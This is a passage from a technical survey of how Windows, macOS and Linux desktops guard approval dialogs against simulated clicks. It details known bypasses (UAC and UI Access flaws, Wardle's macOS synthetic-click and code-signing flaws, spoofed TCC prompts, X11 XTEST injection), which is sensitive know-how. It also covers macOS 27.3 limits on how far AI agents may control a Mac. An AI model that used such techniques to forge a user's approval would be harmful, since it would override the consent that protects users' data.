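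Forshaw had described at least one of the flaws in a blog post, as a way around UAC, before he reported it to Microsoft. He believes that Microsoft overlooked it because it was "just a UAC bypass." Microsoft had earlier decided not to treat UAC as a boundary, so it left known flaws unfixed for years and then reused the code in a feature that it did intend to defend.

Forshaw reported one of the UI Access flaws on August 8, 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on November 12, according to Neowin's *Google exposes Windows 11 security flaw after Microsoft fails to patch it*. The patch was incomplete, so Forshaw reopened the case, and the details became public. Microsoft had fixed all nine flaws by the time Forshaw published the UI Access findings in February 2026.

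Besides fixing individual flaws, Microsoft changed how UI Access programs run under Administrator Protection. Windows now starts them with a restricted version of the hidden administrator account's token instead of running them as the limited user, so they no longer read that user's settings. This removes the shared-profile problem for every accessibility program, including those with no known attack.

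The change does not reduce what a UI Access program can do once an attacker controls it. Forshaw warns that anyone who can run code in a high-integrity process can still bypass Administrator Protection. A program with UI Access can also do harm without taking over another process, by sending keystrokes to a window that the user has already elevated. Chester confirmed this on a preview build in June 2025, and spoofy had acknowledged the limitation that January. The limitation is difficult to remove because screen readers and on-screen keyboards need this ability to help their users operate elevated programs.

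### Release status and the promise Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft first released Administrator Protection in an optional Windows 11 update in October 2025. It had disabled the feature by December 1 because of a compatibility problem, which Forshaw thought was probably unrelated to the security flaws. A gradual rollout began on August 27, 2026, with the feature turned off by default, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026).

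Administrator Protection supports the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11. Microsoft plans to add support for Windows Server and its cloud-hosted desktops later. Until then, it recommends standard user accounts for people on the cloud desktops.

Two people replying to Brink in *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* said that the August update had turned on Administrator Protection without their permission. Others reported that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel requested administrator rights at sign-in. These are anecdotes from a Windows forum, but they suggest why Microsoft might hesitate to enable the feature for everyone. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would eventually be on by default.

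Microsoft also changed its security promise in the August release notes, which give no reason for the change. Its earlier description, reproduced in Brink's tutorial, said that the feature "introduces a new security boundary" and that Microsoft would fix reported security bugs. The release notes describe the feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary" and say instead that separate profiles make it harder to gain administrator rights.

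The practical effect of this change is unclear. In June 2026, two months before the new wording appeared, Microsoft treated another bypass as a vulnerability and fixed it. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-42829, a flaw that an attacker with limited rights on the computer could exploit without any action by the user. Microsoft rated it "Important." The company may continue to fix such flaws, particularly if they break the separation between user accounts, but researchers can no longer rely on the explicit promise Microsoft made when it invited them to test the feature.

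Forshaw judged Administrator Protection an improvement over UAC, assuming it would be enabled by default. Malware could still persuade a user to accept a prompt, but Microsoft should at least fix the silent bypasses. When the August rollout began, the feature was not enabled by default and Microsoft had not formally committed to those fixes. An administrator who keeps the default settings still has UAC, with its shared profile and automatic elevation. Forshaw advises against using an administrator account at all with any version of UAC.

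## macOS: how privacy and authorization dialogs came to reject simulated clicks

macOS shows its approval dialogs on the ordinary desktop, among the user's other windows. It has no equivalent of the Windows secure desktop to keep programs away from them, so Apple instead restricts which programs may generate clicks. Apple reached that rule in stages between 2015 and 2018. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who runs the website Objective-See, found flaws in successive versions of the defense in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

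### Authorization dialogs and privacy prompts

An authorization dialog asks for a password or, through Touch ID, a fingerprint. macOS shows one when an installer needs administrator rights, for example. It also asks for an administrator's credentials when someone without root rights runs a debugging tool, according to CERT Polska's *TCC bypass* (2025).

A system process called SecurityAgent displays authorization dialogs. It also displays the prompts that guard the keychain, where macOS stores passwords and private keys (Wardle, 2018, *The Mouse is Mightier than the Sword*). The keychain prompts used to require only a click, which made them an early target for simulated clicks.

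Privacy prompts usually still need only a click. They belong to Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which asks for and records permission to use the camera, the microphone, contacts, photos, certain folders and other apps' data. An app normally reaches these through Apple's programming frameworks. The framework asks a background process called tccd whether the app has permission, according to *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024). tccd triggers a prompt if the app has never asked before and otherwise returns the stored answer.

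An app could try to avoid the prompt by skipping the framework and opening the camera hardware or the files directly. The macOS kernel applies a sandbox policy to every process, and that policy refers many such attempts to tccd as well.

In *Your Apps and the Future of macOS Security*, a talk at Apple's developer conference, Martel, Yancey and Jacobson (2018) explained that macOS remembers each answer so that people see only one prompt per app for each kind of data. One forged click on Allow can therefore give an app lasting access.

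Users can't grant the most powerful permissions from a prompt. To let an app read the whole disk or control other apps, they have to turn on a switch in System Settings. Those switches also need protection from simulated clicks, as the prompts do.

### The TCC database

A program that could edit the stored answers would not need to simulate a click. TCC keeps them in database files, one for each user and one for the whole computer. Full Disk Access, the permission to read nearly every file, appears only in the system-wide database, according to Huntress' *Full Transparency*. A separate service called locationd, rather than TCC, handles location permissions, according to *Resetting TCC*.

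Wardle describes how Dropbox's installer wrote its own permission to control the computer into the database, so users never saw the usual request. The ColdRoot malware tried the same thing. Apple responded by placing the database under System Integrity Protection (SIP), which stops even root processes from changing protected parts of the system.

The user's own database remained less protected, because a program with Full Disk Access could change it. A user who gave an app permission to read files therefore also let it grant itself other permissions. According to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Apple moved this database into a protected system container in macOS 27, and programs with Full Disk Access can no longer change it. The system-wide database stayed where it was. A reader of that post added that both databases can still be changed if someone turns SIP off.

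The move broke some legitimate software. One team had been testing apps on virtual machines with permissions already written into the database, so that prompts would not interrupt the tests. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, replied in *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups* that the location and structure of the files were never meant for outside use, and suggested approving the prompts once by hand and then copying the virtual machine. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, the developer of a backup program reported that the program could no longer detect whether it had Full Disk Access, because its check relied on trying to read the old file.

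macOS 27 also removes one prompt entirely. An app that tried to read another developer's app data used to trigger a request for permission. Now macOS refuses by default, and the user has to find the setting to allow it, according to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. Software has no prompt to click, but the user may not learn why the app failed, since the refusal can look like a missing file.

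### Secure event input

Passwords typed into authorization dialogs also need protection from keyloggers. macOS lets programs receive a copy of everything the user types, which is how keyboard shortcut tools, text expanders and keyloggers work. While the user is typing in a password field, macOS turns on secure event input, which sends keystrokes only to the program that owns the field.

Secure event input keeps the password secret, but it does not prove that a person typed the password. It also does not protect against an imitation prompt, because the malware that drew the window controls the password field.

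### Early malware and the first filters

Early versions of macOS treated a click from a program much like a click from a mouse, and malware exploited this. Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018), a post by Wardle, gives three examples. DevilRobber, found in 2011, used AppleScript to press the button on the keychain prompt and then copied out passwords. Genieo, an adware program, clicked Allow when Safari asked whether to install its browser extension. FruitFly let a remote attacker move the pointer, click and type, which was enough to answer a keychain prompt.

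Apple first fixed the keychain prompt, which guarded sensitive data. In October 2015, it addressed the vulnerability CVE-2015-5943 by "disabling synthetic clicks for keychain access windows," according to Apple's *About the security content of OS X El Capitan 10.11.1* (2015). The fix applied only to those windows, so the rest of the desktop still accepted simulated input.

By High Sierra, the 2017 version of macOS, Apple had extended the filter to more windows. To press a button on a keychain prompt, a script needed assistive access, a permission the user grants in settings. When a program generated a click in another way, macOS checked the program's permission only if the click targeted a protected window. Wardle noticed that the protected windows were Apple's own security windows. Other companies' security tools had to protect their alerts themselves. The firewall Little Snitch, for example,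 checked where each click came from and made exceptions for Apple's screen-sharing programs, so that someone could still answer an alert remotely.

Filtering clicks by sender could also block real people. A Mac owner asked for help in *unable to unblock developer in security & privacy preferences pane* (February 2018) because nothing happened when they clicked to approve software from Google. The log showed that macOS had dropped the click because it came from a process other than the system or the settings window.

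### Clicks that macOS attributed to itself

The filter treated clicks generated by macOS itself as safe because they normally began with a person using a device. Wardle showed twice that such clicks were not always safe.

The first flaw, CVE-2017-7150, involved an accessibility feature that lets people click by pressing keys. When the feature converted a key press into a click, macOS labeled the click as its own, and protected dialogs accepted it. But a program could generate the key press, and the filter did not check where the key press came from. Software with no special rights could therefore approve keychain prompts and copy the user's passwords.

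Apple (2017) described the fix in its October advisory as requiring the user's password at keychain prompts, which had previously asked only for consent. This change could not protect dialogs that still accepted a click alone.

Wardle found the second flaw by accident while testing that repair. A copying mistake in the test program produced a malformed click. macOS should have ignored the click but instead corrected it and labeled the corrected part as coming from the system. Protected windows accepted the result, as Objective-See reported in August 2018.

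One of those windows controlled kernel extensions, which add code to the core of the operating system. High Sierra had begun to require the user's approval before loading an extension from a company other than Apple. Only root could load extensions, so the approval guarded against software that already had root rights. Such software could install a legitimate driver with a known flaw and use the flaw to take over the kernel. Root processes therefore had a reason to forge this approval, though they generally have little reason to forge others.

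Wardle also found that many privacy prompts did not filter out simulated clicks. On High Sierra 10.13.6, malware could click through alerts for location, contacts and calendar events without exploiting a bug. Apple had protected the older security dialogs but left the newer privacy prompts open to the kind of simulated clicks Genieo had used.

A user at the computer might see the pointer move and the alert disappear. But the dialogs also responded to simulated clicks when the screen brightness was at zero, so malware could wait until the user had walked away.

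### Mojave's rule about who may click

Apple changed its approach in 2018 with macOS Mojave. Martel and colleagues told developers that the macOS security model relies on people making decisions for themselves, so the system has to distinguish a person's choice from "software driving the UI on their behalf." Earlier fixes had protected particular dialogs, but by then macOS required user decisions in too many places to protect them one at a time.

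Mojave therefore restricts which programs can send simulated input, whatthe target. A program can post clicks and keystrokes only if the user has specifically approved it in settings. Programs that alter other input on its way to an app need the same approval, though those that only listen to it do not. The setting sits alongside the existing Accessibility permission, which lets one app control others.

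This closed the gap that Wardle had found in privacy prompts, because an unapproved program could no longer click on anything. It also protected alerts from other companies' security tools. Objective-See called the change "clearly the right approach," but said it would probably break many legitimate apps.

Under Apple's rule, a program can generate clicks once the user approves it, so the rule does not guarantee that a dialog can tell a person from a program. Apple's engineers described such a program as able to "effectively impersonate" the user. The protection provided by many separate prompts therefore came to depend on one approval and on macOS correctly identifying the approved program.

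### The list of exempted apps

macOS also allowed some programs to click without the user's approval. To keep older apps working, Apple shipped a list of apps that could use certain protected functions, including simulated input. Each entry specified an app, its developer and sometimes its version. The media player VLC was on the list.

Wardle's *A Subtle Code-Signing Issue* showed that macOS didn't fully check these apps' digital signatures. A signature identifies an app's developer and reveals whether anyone has changed its files, but macOS checked only the identity. It therefore accepted a modified copy of VLC as the original, and that copy could click Allow on the prompts that Mojave was supposed to protect.

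Malware could supply its own copy of VLC if the user did not have it. Wardle told SecurityWeek that macOS accepted a listed app even if malware had downloaded it just to generate clicks (*Hackers Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks*, 2019). This was possible because the Mac exemption, unlike the Windows one for UI Access programs, did not depend on where the app was stored.

Wardle disclosed the flaw in June 2019, about a week after reporting it to Apple. It was then unclear what Apple would do. His slides describe it as "already mitigated" but give no CVE number and do not explain the fix.

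Apple's own accessibility software later had a similar problem. In December 2025, Apple fixed CVE-2025-43530, which let an app reach private data without permission. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-51019* (2025), an app could exploit the trust macOS placed in components of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, and a delay between macOS checking something and using it. Forshaw had found both kinds of mistake in the Windows exemption for accessibility software.

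### Prompts that name the wrong app

Even if only a person can click Allow, a prompt with false information can lead them to grant access they didn't intend. In May 2025, Apple fixed a flaw that let any app display a genuine permission prompt under another app's name. A user could think they were giving Voice Memos access to the microphone when they were giving it to malware.

Noah Gregory, who discovered the flaw, explains it in wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* (2025). Requests to tccd could identify an app in two places. tccd used one for the name in the prompt and the other to record which app received the permission, without checking that they matched. The mistake was in the code that handles one app's requests to control another, but a program could also use this kind of request to ask for the camera or microphone.

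Gregory pointed out that any app can see which other apps are running and which one is in front. Malware could therefore make its prompt less suspicious by waiting to show it until the user opened a suitable app. The user would decide and click for themselves, so a filter on simulated input would not block the click.

Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.5* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-31250 and credits Gregory. The entry describes it only as "an information disclosure issue" that Apple addressed with better privacy controls. In Gregory's tests after the update, tccd silently ignored the mismatched requests. Gregory had suggested simply checking that the two identifications matched, but found that Apple had made broader changes.

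Apple released updates for two older versions, Ventura and Sonoma, on the same day. Gregory tested the Sonoma update and found that the flaw could still be exploited. Apple then confirmed that it would not fix the flaw in the older versions.

A prompt can also show a trusted app's name after someone has changed the app's code. Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026) describes how malware running as the current user could replace the main program inside a trusted app without triggering an authorization dialog. When the altered app requested protected files or keychain secrets, the prompt still showed the trusted app's name. Apple decided not to fix this. According to CyberInsider's *macOS flaw lets malware replace trusted apps without security warnings*, Apple argued that the attacker must already be running malware as the user, the method does not bypass TCC, and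 the user still has to approve the request.

Apple is right that the user still has to approve, but approval gives little protection if the name on the prompt no longer identifies the code that will receive the access. The first argument is also weak, because privacy prompts are supposed to restrain software running as the current user. CERT Polska described a related problem in apps that let other code run inside them. The intruding code can use any permissions the app already has, and any new prompt appears under the app's name.

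The app's developer also writes part of the prompt. Apps built for Mojave or later must include a sentence explaining why they want the data, and macOS displays it. This helps people understand an honest request, but a malicious developer can write a convincing sentence too.

Other flaws have let attackers bypass the prompt, so blocking simulated clicks did not stop them. Microsoft's *Sploitlight* (2025) describes one involving Spotlight, the macOS search system. Apple fixed that flaw in March 2025. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026) describes another in Archive Utility, the built-in program for compressed files. The Archive Utility flaw affected macOS 26.0 through 26.3.2 and gave an attacker access to protected files even if the user had clicked Don't Allow.

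### What Apple documents about simulated input

Apple's current public guidance is less specific than its 2018 talk. *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, part of Apple's platform security guide, explains that accessibility and automation features need the user's permission so that they don't bypass other protections. It does not mention simulated clicks, so it leaves open whether privacy prompts accept them from an approved app. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, written for ordinary users, advises them to grant accessibility access only to apps they know and trust.

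Apple has documented the 2015 block on simulated clicks in keychain windows, the 2017 password requirement, and Mojave's restriction on senders. Wardle's tests and system logs are the sources for how High Sierra decided which clicks to drop, and for the evidence that some prompts had no filter. Apple may have changed these mechanisms since then without announcing it.

Apple may also have added a defense against steered clicks. In *"System Extension Blocked" pop-up cann't be click on macOS 12.4*, a developer reported that after an update, a watermarking program stopped people from clicking a system alert. The program covered the screen with a transparent window that was meant to let clicks through, and it still did for other windows. Refusing clicks on a covered alert would make sense as a precaution, but Apple did not explain the behavior, and it may have been a bug.

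There is little public evidence on the more important question of whether an approved program can answer Apple's own prompts. In *Autogenerated UI Test Runner Blocked By Local Network Permission Prompt*, brian-bcny reported in June 2025 that a script could press Allow on the prompt for local-network access on a company's test machines. The machines ran macOS 15.5, seven years after Mojave introduced its rule. This is one developer's experience with one prompt, and it doesn't contradict Apple's statement, which allowed for programs that the user had approved. But it suggests that at least one privacy prompt relies on macOS to block clicks from unapproved programs and doesn't itself require a person to click.

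## macOS: the permission that lets one app control others

macOS lets a program click and type for the user once the user has approved it, and the main approval of this kind is the Accessibility permission. It gives the program control of nearly every app on the Mac. A person grants it once, usually to get a useful tool working, and it normally lasts until someone turns it off. In autumn 2026, Apple began to narrow the permission, after warning that AI agents made broad access to a Mac more dangerous. The narrower version is part of macOS 27.3, which was still in beta in early December.

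### What the permission allows

Apple's accessibility interface lets screen readers, voice control and similar tools work with other apps. Each app describes its windows as a tree of elements, such as menus, buttons and text fields. An element has properties, including its label and contents, and may have actions, such as "press." A program with the permission can do three things:

- **Read controls.** It can read the labels, positions and contents of controls in other apps' windows, so it can often find the right button without analyzing a picture of the screen.
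- **Press controls.** It can tell a button to perform its "press" action. The pointer doesn't move, and no mouse click takes place.
- **Post events.** It can send keystrokes and clicks that reach apps much as if they came from a keyboard or mouse.

The name "Accessibility" refers to the people Apple had in mind and gives little idea of how much the permission allows. By macOS 27.2, System Settings had a switch with a more explicit name, "Device Control and Data Access." According to Apple's description, reproduced in Hackett (2026), *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, an app with this access can view and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, track websites, record the screen and control any other app.

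### The neighboring permissions

In macOS 15, several other settings sound similar to Accessibility, but only Accessibility lets a program press other apps' buttons. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* lists the settings separately.

| Setting | What it allows | Enough to click in other apps' windows? |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Reading and operating other apps' controls, posting clicks and keystrokes | Yes |
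| Automation | Sending another app commands that it supports | Not by itself |
| Input Monitoring | Observing the keyboard, mouse and trackpad | No |
| Screen & System Audio Recording | Capturing the screen and sound | No |
| Full Disk Access | Reading nearly every file, including other apps' data | No |

Automation is the permission most easily confused with Accessibility. It covers Apple events, which are messages one app uses to send another a command, such as to create an email. Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac* describes this as using the second app's features without opening it yourself. The second app's developer decides which commands it supports. The user approves each pair of apps separately, so an app allowed to send commands to Mail still needs approval to send them to Calendar.

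The settings also overlap. A developer found that an app with Accessibility permission on macOS 15 could listen to the keyboard without appearing in the Input Monitoring list. Someone who checked only that list for apps that could see their typing would have missed this one.

### Whether a program can grant itself more

According to Apple, when an app requests Accessibility access, macOS shows an alert whose button only opens System Settings, where the user turns on the switch. N-able's *macOS security settings*, a set of instructions for a remote-control product, tells customers to enter an administrator's credentials when macOS asks for them. When adding the product manually, an administrator has to do this at the Mac itself. This is expected, because a remote-control tool can't operate the settings until it has permission to control the Mac.

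System Settings is an app with buttons and switches like any other. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, quotes a list of powers that users of macOS 27.3 must confirm before they give an app unrestricted control, and the list includes control of the Mac's settings. So a program that has the Accessibility permission can probably open the page that grants Full Disk Access and operate the switch, which leaves the credential prompt as the remaining barrier.

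That barrier is much stronger than another OK button. A program can't supply a fingerprint, and secure event input should keep it from reading the password as the user types. But a program might get the password another way, for example if the user gave it to an AI agent meant to work unattended. The program would still need the prompt to accept its simulated keystrokes, and it is unclear whether Apple's password prompts do.

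Organizations can approve apps centrally on the Macs they manage, so the person using the Mac may never have made the decision. They used to grant the Accessibility permission through a configuration profile, a file of settings that a management server sends to each Mac. Quinn, the Apple support engineer, explained in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta* that macOS 27.0 removed this ability and that a newer management system replaces it.

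Users also need to be able to see what access they have granted so that they can turn it off. In *Binary executable requires Accessibility Permissions in Tahoe*, a developer reported that an app had disappeared from the Accessibility list after an update to macOS 26.1, although its access still worked. Quinn replied that version 26.1 had a serious bug in this area.

### Which program the grant covers

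For ordinary apps with their own windows, it is roughly true that each grant belongs to one app, as the settings page suggests. This is much less true for command-line tools, which have no windows and often run inside another program.

macOS handles such tools through what the Eclectic Light Company calls the attribution chain. Suppose an app uses a small command-line tool to index the user's documents. The tool has no interface through which to ask for consent, so macOS looks for the app that started it and applies that app's permissions. If the user runs the same tool from Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, macOS treats Terminal as the parent. The Eclectic Light Company notes that many people give Terminal Full Disk Access for this reason. Every command they run there can then use that access, including commands they copied from a website or that an AI agent wrote.

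A shared runtime causes a similar problem. Node runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and thousands of unrelated packages run through it. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions*, part of the documentation for an open-source AI agent, warns that macOS grants Accessibility to the program it identifies. If that program is a shared copy of Node, any JavaScript package that runs through it may inherit the ability to control the screen. The list in System Settings shows only "node," so the user can't tell which packages the permission covers. OpenClaw advises against granting Accessibility to a copy of Node unless the user trusts every script and package that runs through it.

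The documentation recommends giving the permission to a signed app or helper with its own identity instead. macOS ties a grant to the app's code signature, bundle identifier (such as ai.openclaw.mac) and location on the disk. If any of these changes, macOS treats the app as new and may drop the permission. An app built without a proper certificate gets a new identity with each build, and OpenClaw warns that the permission prompts can then disappear until the developer clears the old entries. This makes it tempting to grant the permission to Terminal or Node, which change less often.

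A dedicated helper is safer only if it restricts which programs can send it instructions. If it performs clicks for any program that sends a request, those programs have the permission in practice, even if System Settings lists the helper under its correct name.

### The Full Disk Access warning of October 2026

On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access, according to *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* (Bell, 2026). Apple says the permission covers ordinary files, data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, backups, and some administrative settings for every user.

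According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, the permission largely bypasses macOS's privacy controls so that backup apps can work. Apple warned that some developers were using it in ways that could expose users' files, messages and browsing history without the users fully understanding the risk, which it expected more capable and autonomous AI agents to increase. Apple also noted that access to a person's messages affects the people who wrote to them, who have no say.

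Apple promised that users would be able to grant the permission only with "very explicit user action" (quoted in Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*). The announcement gave no date and didn't describe the new controls.

### How macOS 27.3 splits the permission

On November 16, Apple released the second beta of macOS 27.3 and told developers that it would split "Device Control and Data Access" in two (MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026)).

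- **Accessibility** is now for assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice control. Developers can request an entitlement, a special capability that becomes part of the app's signature, to keep the setup process they had before.
- **System & App Protection Override** is for other apps that control the Mac, including automation tools and AI agents.

The second setting lets the user choose which apps a program may control. Hackett relays the example of a tool that can control Mail but not Messages. The user can also remove the limit. In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) quotes Apple's warning, from its support page, that the program can then control the whole Mac, see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke.

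Users can make an app ask each time it needs access. A blue indicator appears in the menu bar when one app controls another through the override.

Full Disk Access received a similar redesign, which Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes step by step:

1. The user clicks a plus button and finds the app on the disk. Earlier versions usually listed the app already.
2. The default button lets the user choose particular folders. A second button bypasses the protections.
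3. If the user chooses the bypass, macOS lists the kinds of data the app could reach, each with its own red OK button. The user has to click all of them before the final button works.
4. The user enters a password and clicks "Modify Settings."

These changes apply only to new requests. Permissions that users granted earlier stay in effect, and Apple said that apps it already knows would keep their existing behavior for now, even without an entitlement (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). An AI agent that had unlimited control before the update therefore keeps it unless the user changes the setting.

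### Private Folders

The third beta added Private Folders in early December. The feature lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, according to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. The prompt shows how many emails the app could reach, according to AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) and Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. Levytam reports that it also shows the number of messages.

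A number is easier to understand than a general warning about "data." Someone who wants help with one email may hesitate if they learn that the app could read 40,000. But Private Folders also moves a decision from a settings page that the user has to find to a prompt that an app can trigger. If the prompt needs only a click, its safety depends on macOS rejecting clicks from other programs.

### What the redesign narrows

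The choice of target apps is the most important change for approval dialogs. Since Mojave, macOS had mainly checked which program was sending a click. macOS 27.3 also checks whether an approved program may control the app it is trying to act on, so a tool allowed to control only Mail should be unable to operate System Settings or press Allow on a permission prompt.

This depends on how well macOS enforces the limit. When a program presses a button through the accessibility interface, the request identifies the app that owns the button, so macOS can check it against the user's list. A simulated mouse click may specify only a point on the screen, and the window at that point can change, so macOS would have to check each click when it arrives. Wardle's work on earlier versions showed that Apple could easily get such checks wrong.

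The list also restricts an agent only as much as the apps on it are restricted. Tsai found that the unrestricted override didn't seem to include Full Disk Access, but that a program could still reach some of the same data by controlling other apps. If a user lets an agent control only Terminal, the agent can type any command there and use whatever access Terminal has, which can cover most of the Mac.

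The red OK buttons do little to stop a program from forging the user's approval, because a program that can click one can click them all. They do slow down a person, who might then read at least some of the warnings. The main obstacle for software is the password at the end, which earlier versions already asked for.

The menu-bar indicator could help a user notice a program that is acting without their knowledge. However, Tsai quotes a report that a Terminal command hides it. If so, malware running under the user's account may be able to hide it too. The indicator also appears for harmless tools. As far as Pogorelec knows, this was testers' main complaint, and one called it "super annoying" for window managers they had already approved. People who see the indicator all day because of a window manager will probably stop noticing it.

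### What the user still has to judge

The new choices help only if people know which apps and folders a tool needs. Tsai quotes Apple's advice that users who aren't sure should contact the app's developer. That is reasonable if the developer is honest, but the developer is also the party that wants the access, and a dishonest one can tell people to choose everything.

macOS cannot determine the answer for them either. The writer Nick Heer, whom Tsai quotes, gives the example of Unclack, a small app that mutes the microphone while its user types. Unclack has to monitor the keyboard constantly, as a keylogger does, and Apple has no good technical way to tell the two apart. Heer worries that people will take the warnings less seriously if ordinary utilities trigger them.

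Viticci expects experienced users to "happily click through" the warnings for AI agents they already use. He still prefers the new design because other people can limit an agent to certain folders, which he thinks could make them more willing to try one. John Gruber, another longtime Apple writer, also welcomed the changes and thought they gave users more control. Both wrote within a day or so of the beta's release, before anyone could know what ordinary users would choose.

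### What developers object to

Developers of automation tools object most to the interruptions. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work on a Mac without supervision, and complained that Apple had added more. Steinberger's Mac had no data to protect, but still couldn't build apps unattended. The complaint is partly justified, because macOS has no setting that relaxes its protections on a machine that holds nothing private. But such a setting would need its own protection, since attackers would want to use malware to turn it on.

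Other developers said they couldn't make the new system work smoothly. In the second beta, an app couldn't request specific folders or check which ones the user had chosen, so developers had to write instructions and rely on users to follow them. Kevin Grant doubted that apps would handle every combination of choices correctly and wanted developers to propose the combinations. Private Folders seems to answer part of this objection, since apps can now request specific folders. Tsai also asked for read-only access, so that apps that only need to read files couldn't change them.

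The entitlement may spare users of assistive tools the new warnings, which matters to people who find each extra click difficult. But it also gives Apple a say in which apps count as assistive, and the process may be harder for volunteers, or for someone writing a tool for one disabled relative, than for a large company. Microsoft makes no such judgment for the UI Access exemption in Windows.

The entitlement doesn't make an assistive app less powerful. Tsai noticed that the beta's Accessibility page still described its apps as able to "control apps as if they were you." An attacker who takes over a screen reader would therefore gain the broad control that Apple is trying to keep from other apps.

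## Linux desktops: input under X11 and under Wayland

On a Linux desktop that runs X11, any program can click in other programs' windows without the user's permission, which macOS requires. X11 is the older of the two window systems that Linux desktops use, and for decades password dialogs received their keystrokes through it. Its successor, Wayland, stopped programs from clicking in each other's windows. Dictation software, remote support and automated tests still needed that ability, so developers have been adding it back in forms that usually require someone's approval.

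### What every X11 program can do

On an X11 desktop, a program called the X server controls the screen, keyboard and mouse, and other programs connect to it as clients. The server checks whether a client may connect, but after that it normally treats all clients alike, so a calculator has the same power over input as the program that asks for the administrator's password.

An X11 server sends keystrokes only to clients that have asked for them, but any client can find out which windows exist and ask for the keys typed into any of them. The common claim that X11 sends every keystroke to every program is therefore not quite right, as farnz (2025) explained in *There are things that do not work on Wayland yet*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN. Another reader, paulj, tried this, saw no keystrokes, and wondered whether the X developers had closed the hole. They hadn't, and paulj saw nothing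 because he or she had been watching the wrong one of the program's windows.

Clients can also generate input through an extension called XTEST. Drake writes in *XTEST Extension Protocol* that it was meant to let developers test an X server without a person at the keyboard. A client asks the server to simulate a key press, a click or a pointer movement, and the server handles it "just as if the corresponding input device action had occurred." The one difference Drake mentions is that the server may leave simulated pointer movements out of its movement history.

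XTEST also lets a client bypass server grabs, which a dialog could otherwise use to block automated input. When an X client "grabs the server," the server temporarily stops handling other clients' requests. XTEST lets a client exempt itself so that a test program can keep working whatever the program under test does.

### XSendEvent and its flag

X11 has another function for simulating input, XSendEvent, which people often confuse with XTEST. A client using XTEST simulates a device, and the server chooses which window receives the input, whereas a client using XSendEvent creates the event itself and chooses the window. The server marks XSendEvent events as coming from another client, so the receiving program can detect and ignore them.

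Terminal programs have a strong reason to check whether another program sent an input event, because anything that can type into a terminal can run commands. The xterm terminal discards such events by default. *A short warning on the X11 Editres protocol* (Weimer, 2005) quotes the xterm manual's warning that accepting them creates "a very large security hole." It adds that xterm also supported a largely forgotten protocol through which other clients could change its settings, and so could remove this protection.

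The check also blocked legitimate tools. In 1999, someone on the GNOME mailing list objected that ignoring these events would break Xvoice, a dictation program that used XSendEvent to type what its user said. The reply, in *Re: Gnome-terminal: secure keyboard?*, was that Xvoice should switch to XTEST, as another speech program already had. That was sensible advice for Xvoice, but any client, including malware, can use XTEST to send unmarked events, so refusing marked ones offers little protection.

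### Why grabbing the keyboard was not enough

A password dialog on X11 can "grab" the keyboard, which means asking the server to send it all keystrokes until it releases the grab. The xterm terminal offers this as its "secure keyboard" mode, which is less secure than the name suggests. A grab controls where the server delivers keystrokes, but a client can also ask the server which keys are currently down, and the grab didn't affect the answer, according to the bug report *XQueryKeymap() bypasses security-sensitive keyboard grabs*. The xterm manual, which the report quotes, also warns that X11's input extension lets programs bypass grabs, and recommends a better authorization mechanism than X provides.

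GNOME's developers left the feature out of their own terminal. One of them explained in 2002, in *Re: X-windows security in Gnome*, that once an attacker can connect to the display, the user has already lost. Another developer saw one real benefit in a grab. Users can be sure their password is going to the program they meant, even if a chat window pops up while they are typing it.

A grab does not stop a program from forging an answer to the dialog. The server treats XTEST's key presses like those from a keyboard, so it sends them to the dialog that holds the grab. XSendEvent ignores active grabs.

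### Two attempts to separate X11 programs

X11's developers knew about these problems early. The SECURITY extension, which Wiggins (1996) describes in *Security Extension Specification*, classifies clients as trusted or untrusted based on the credentials they use to connect.

An untrusted client can't read the contents of trusted windows. While the user is typing into a trusted program, the server reports to untrusted clients that no keys are down, refuses their requests to grab the keyboard, and ignores their attempts to change which window receives the keys. It also hides every extension not marked as safe for them.

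According to OSnews, Peter Hofmann tried the extension decades later and found that it stopped keylogging. But untrusted programs could use only two other X11 extensions, so they lost 3D acceleration and display scaling, and their keyboard layouts broke. Users couldn't paste text copied in an untrusted program anywhere else. Firefox ran without trouble, but many programs didn't work at all.

Hofmann's more basic objection was that two classes aren't enough. If a browser and a sandboxed app both run as untrusted, they can spy on each other. Marking either one as trusted gives it power over everything else.

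The X Access Control Extension (XACE) allows finer distinctions. It adds checkpoints, called hooks, wherever the server does something that affects security, such as looking up a window, using a device or delivering an event (Walsh, 2009, *X Access Control Extension Specification*). A separate security module decides whether to allow the action, and XACE enforces the decision. The Linux kernel has a similar framework. A suitable module could give a screen reader access to every window but restrict a game to its own.

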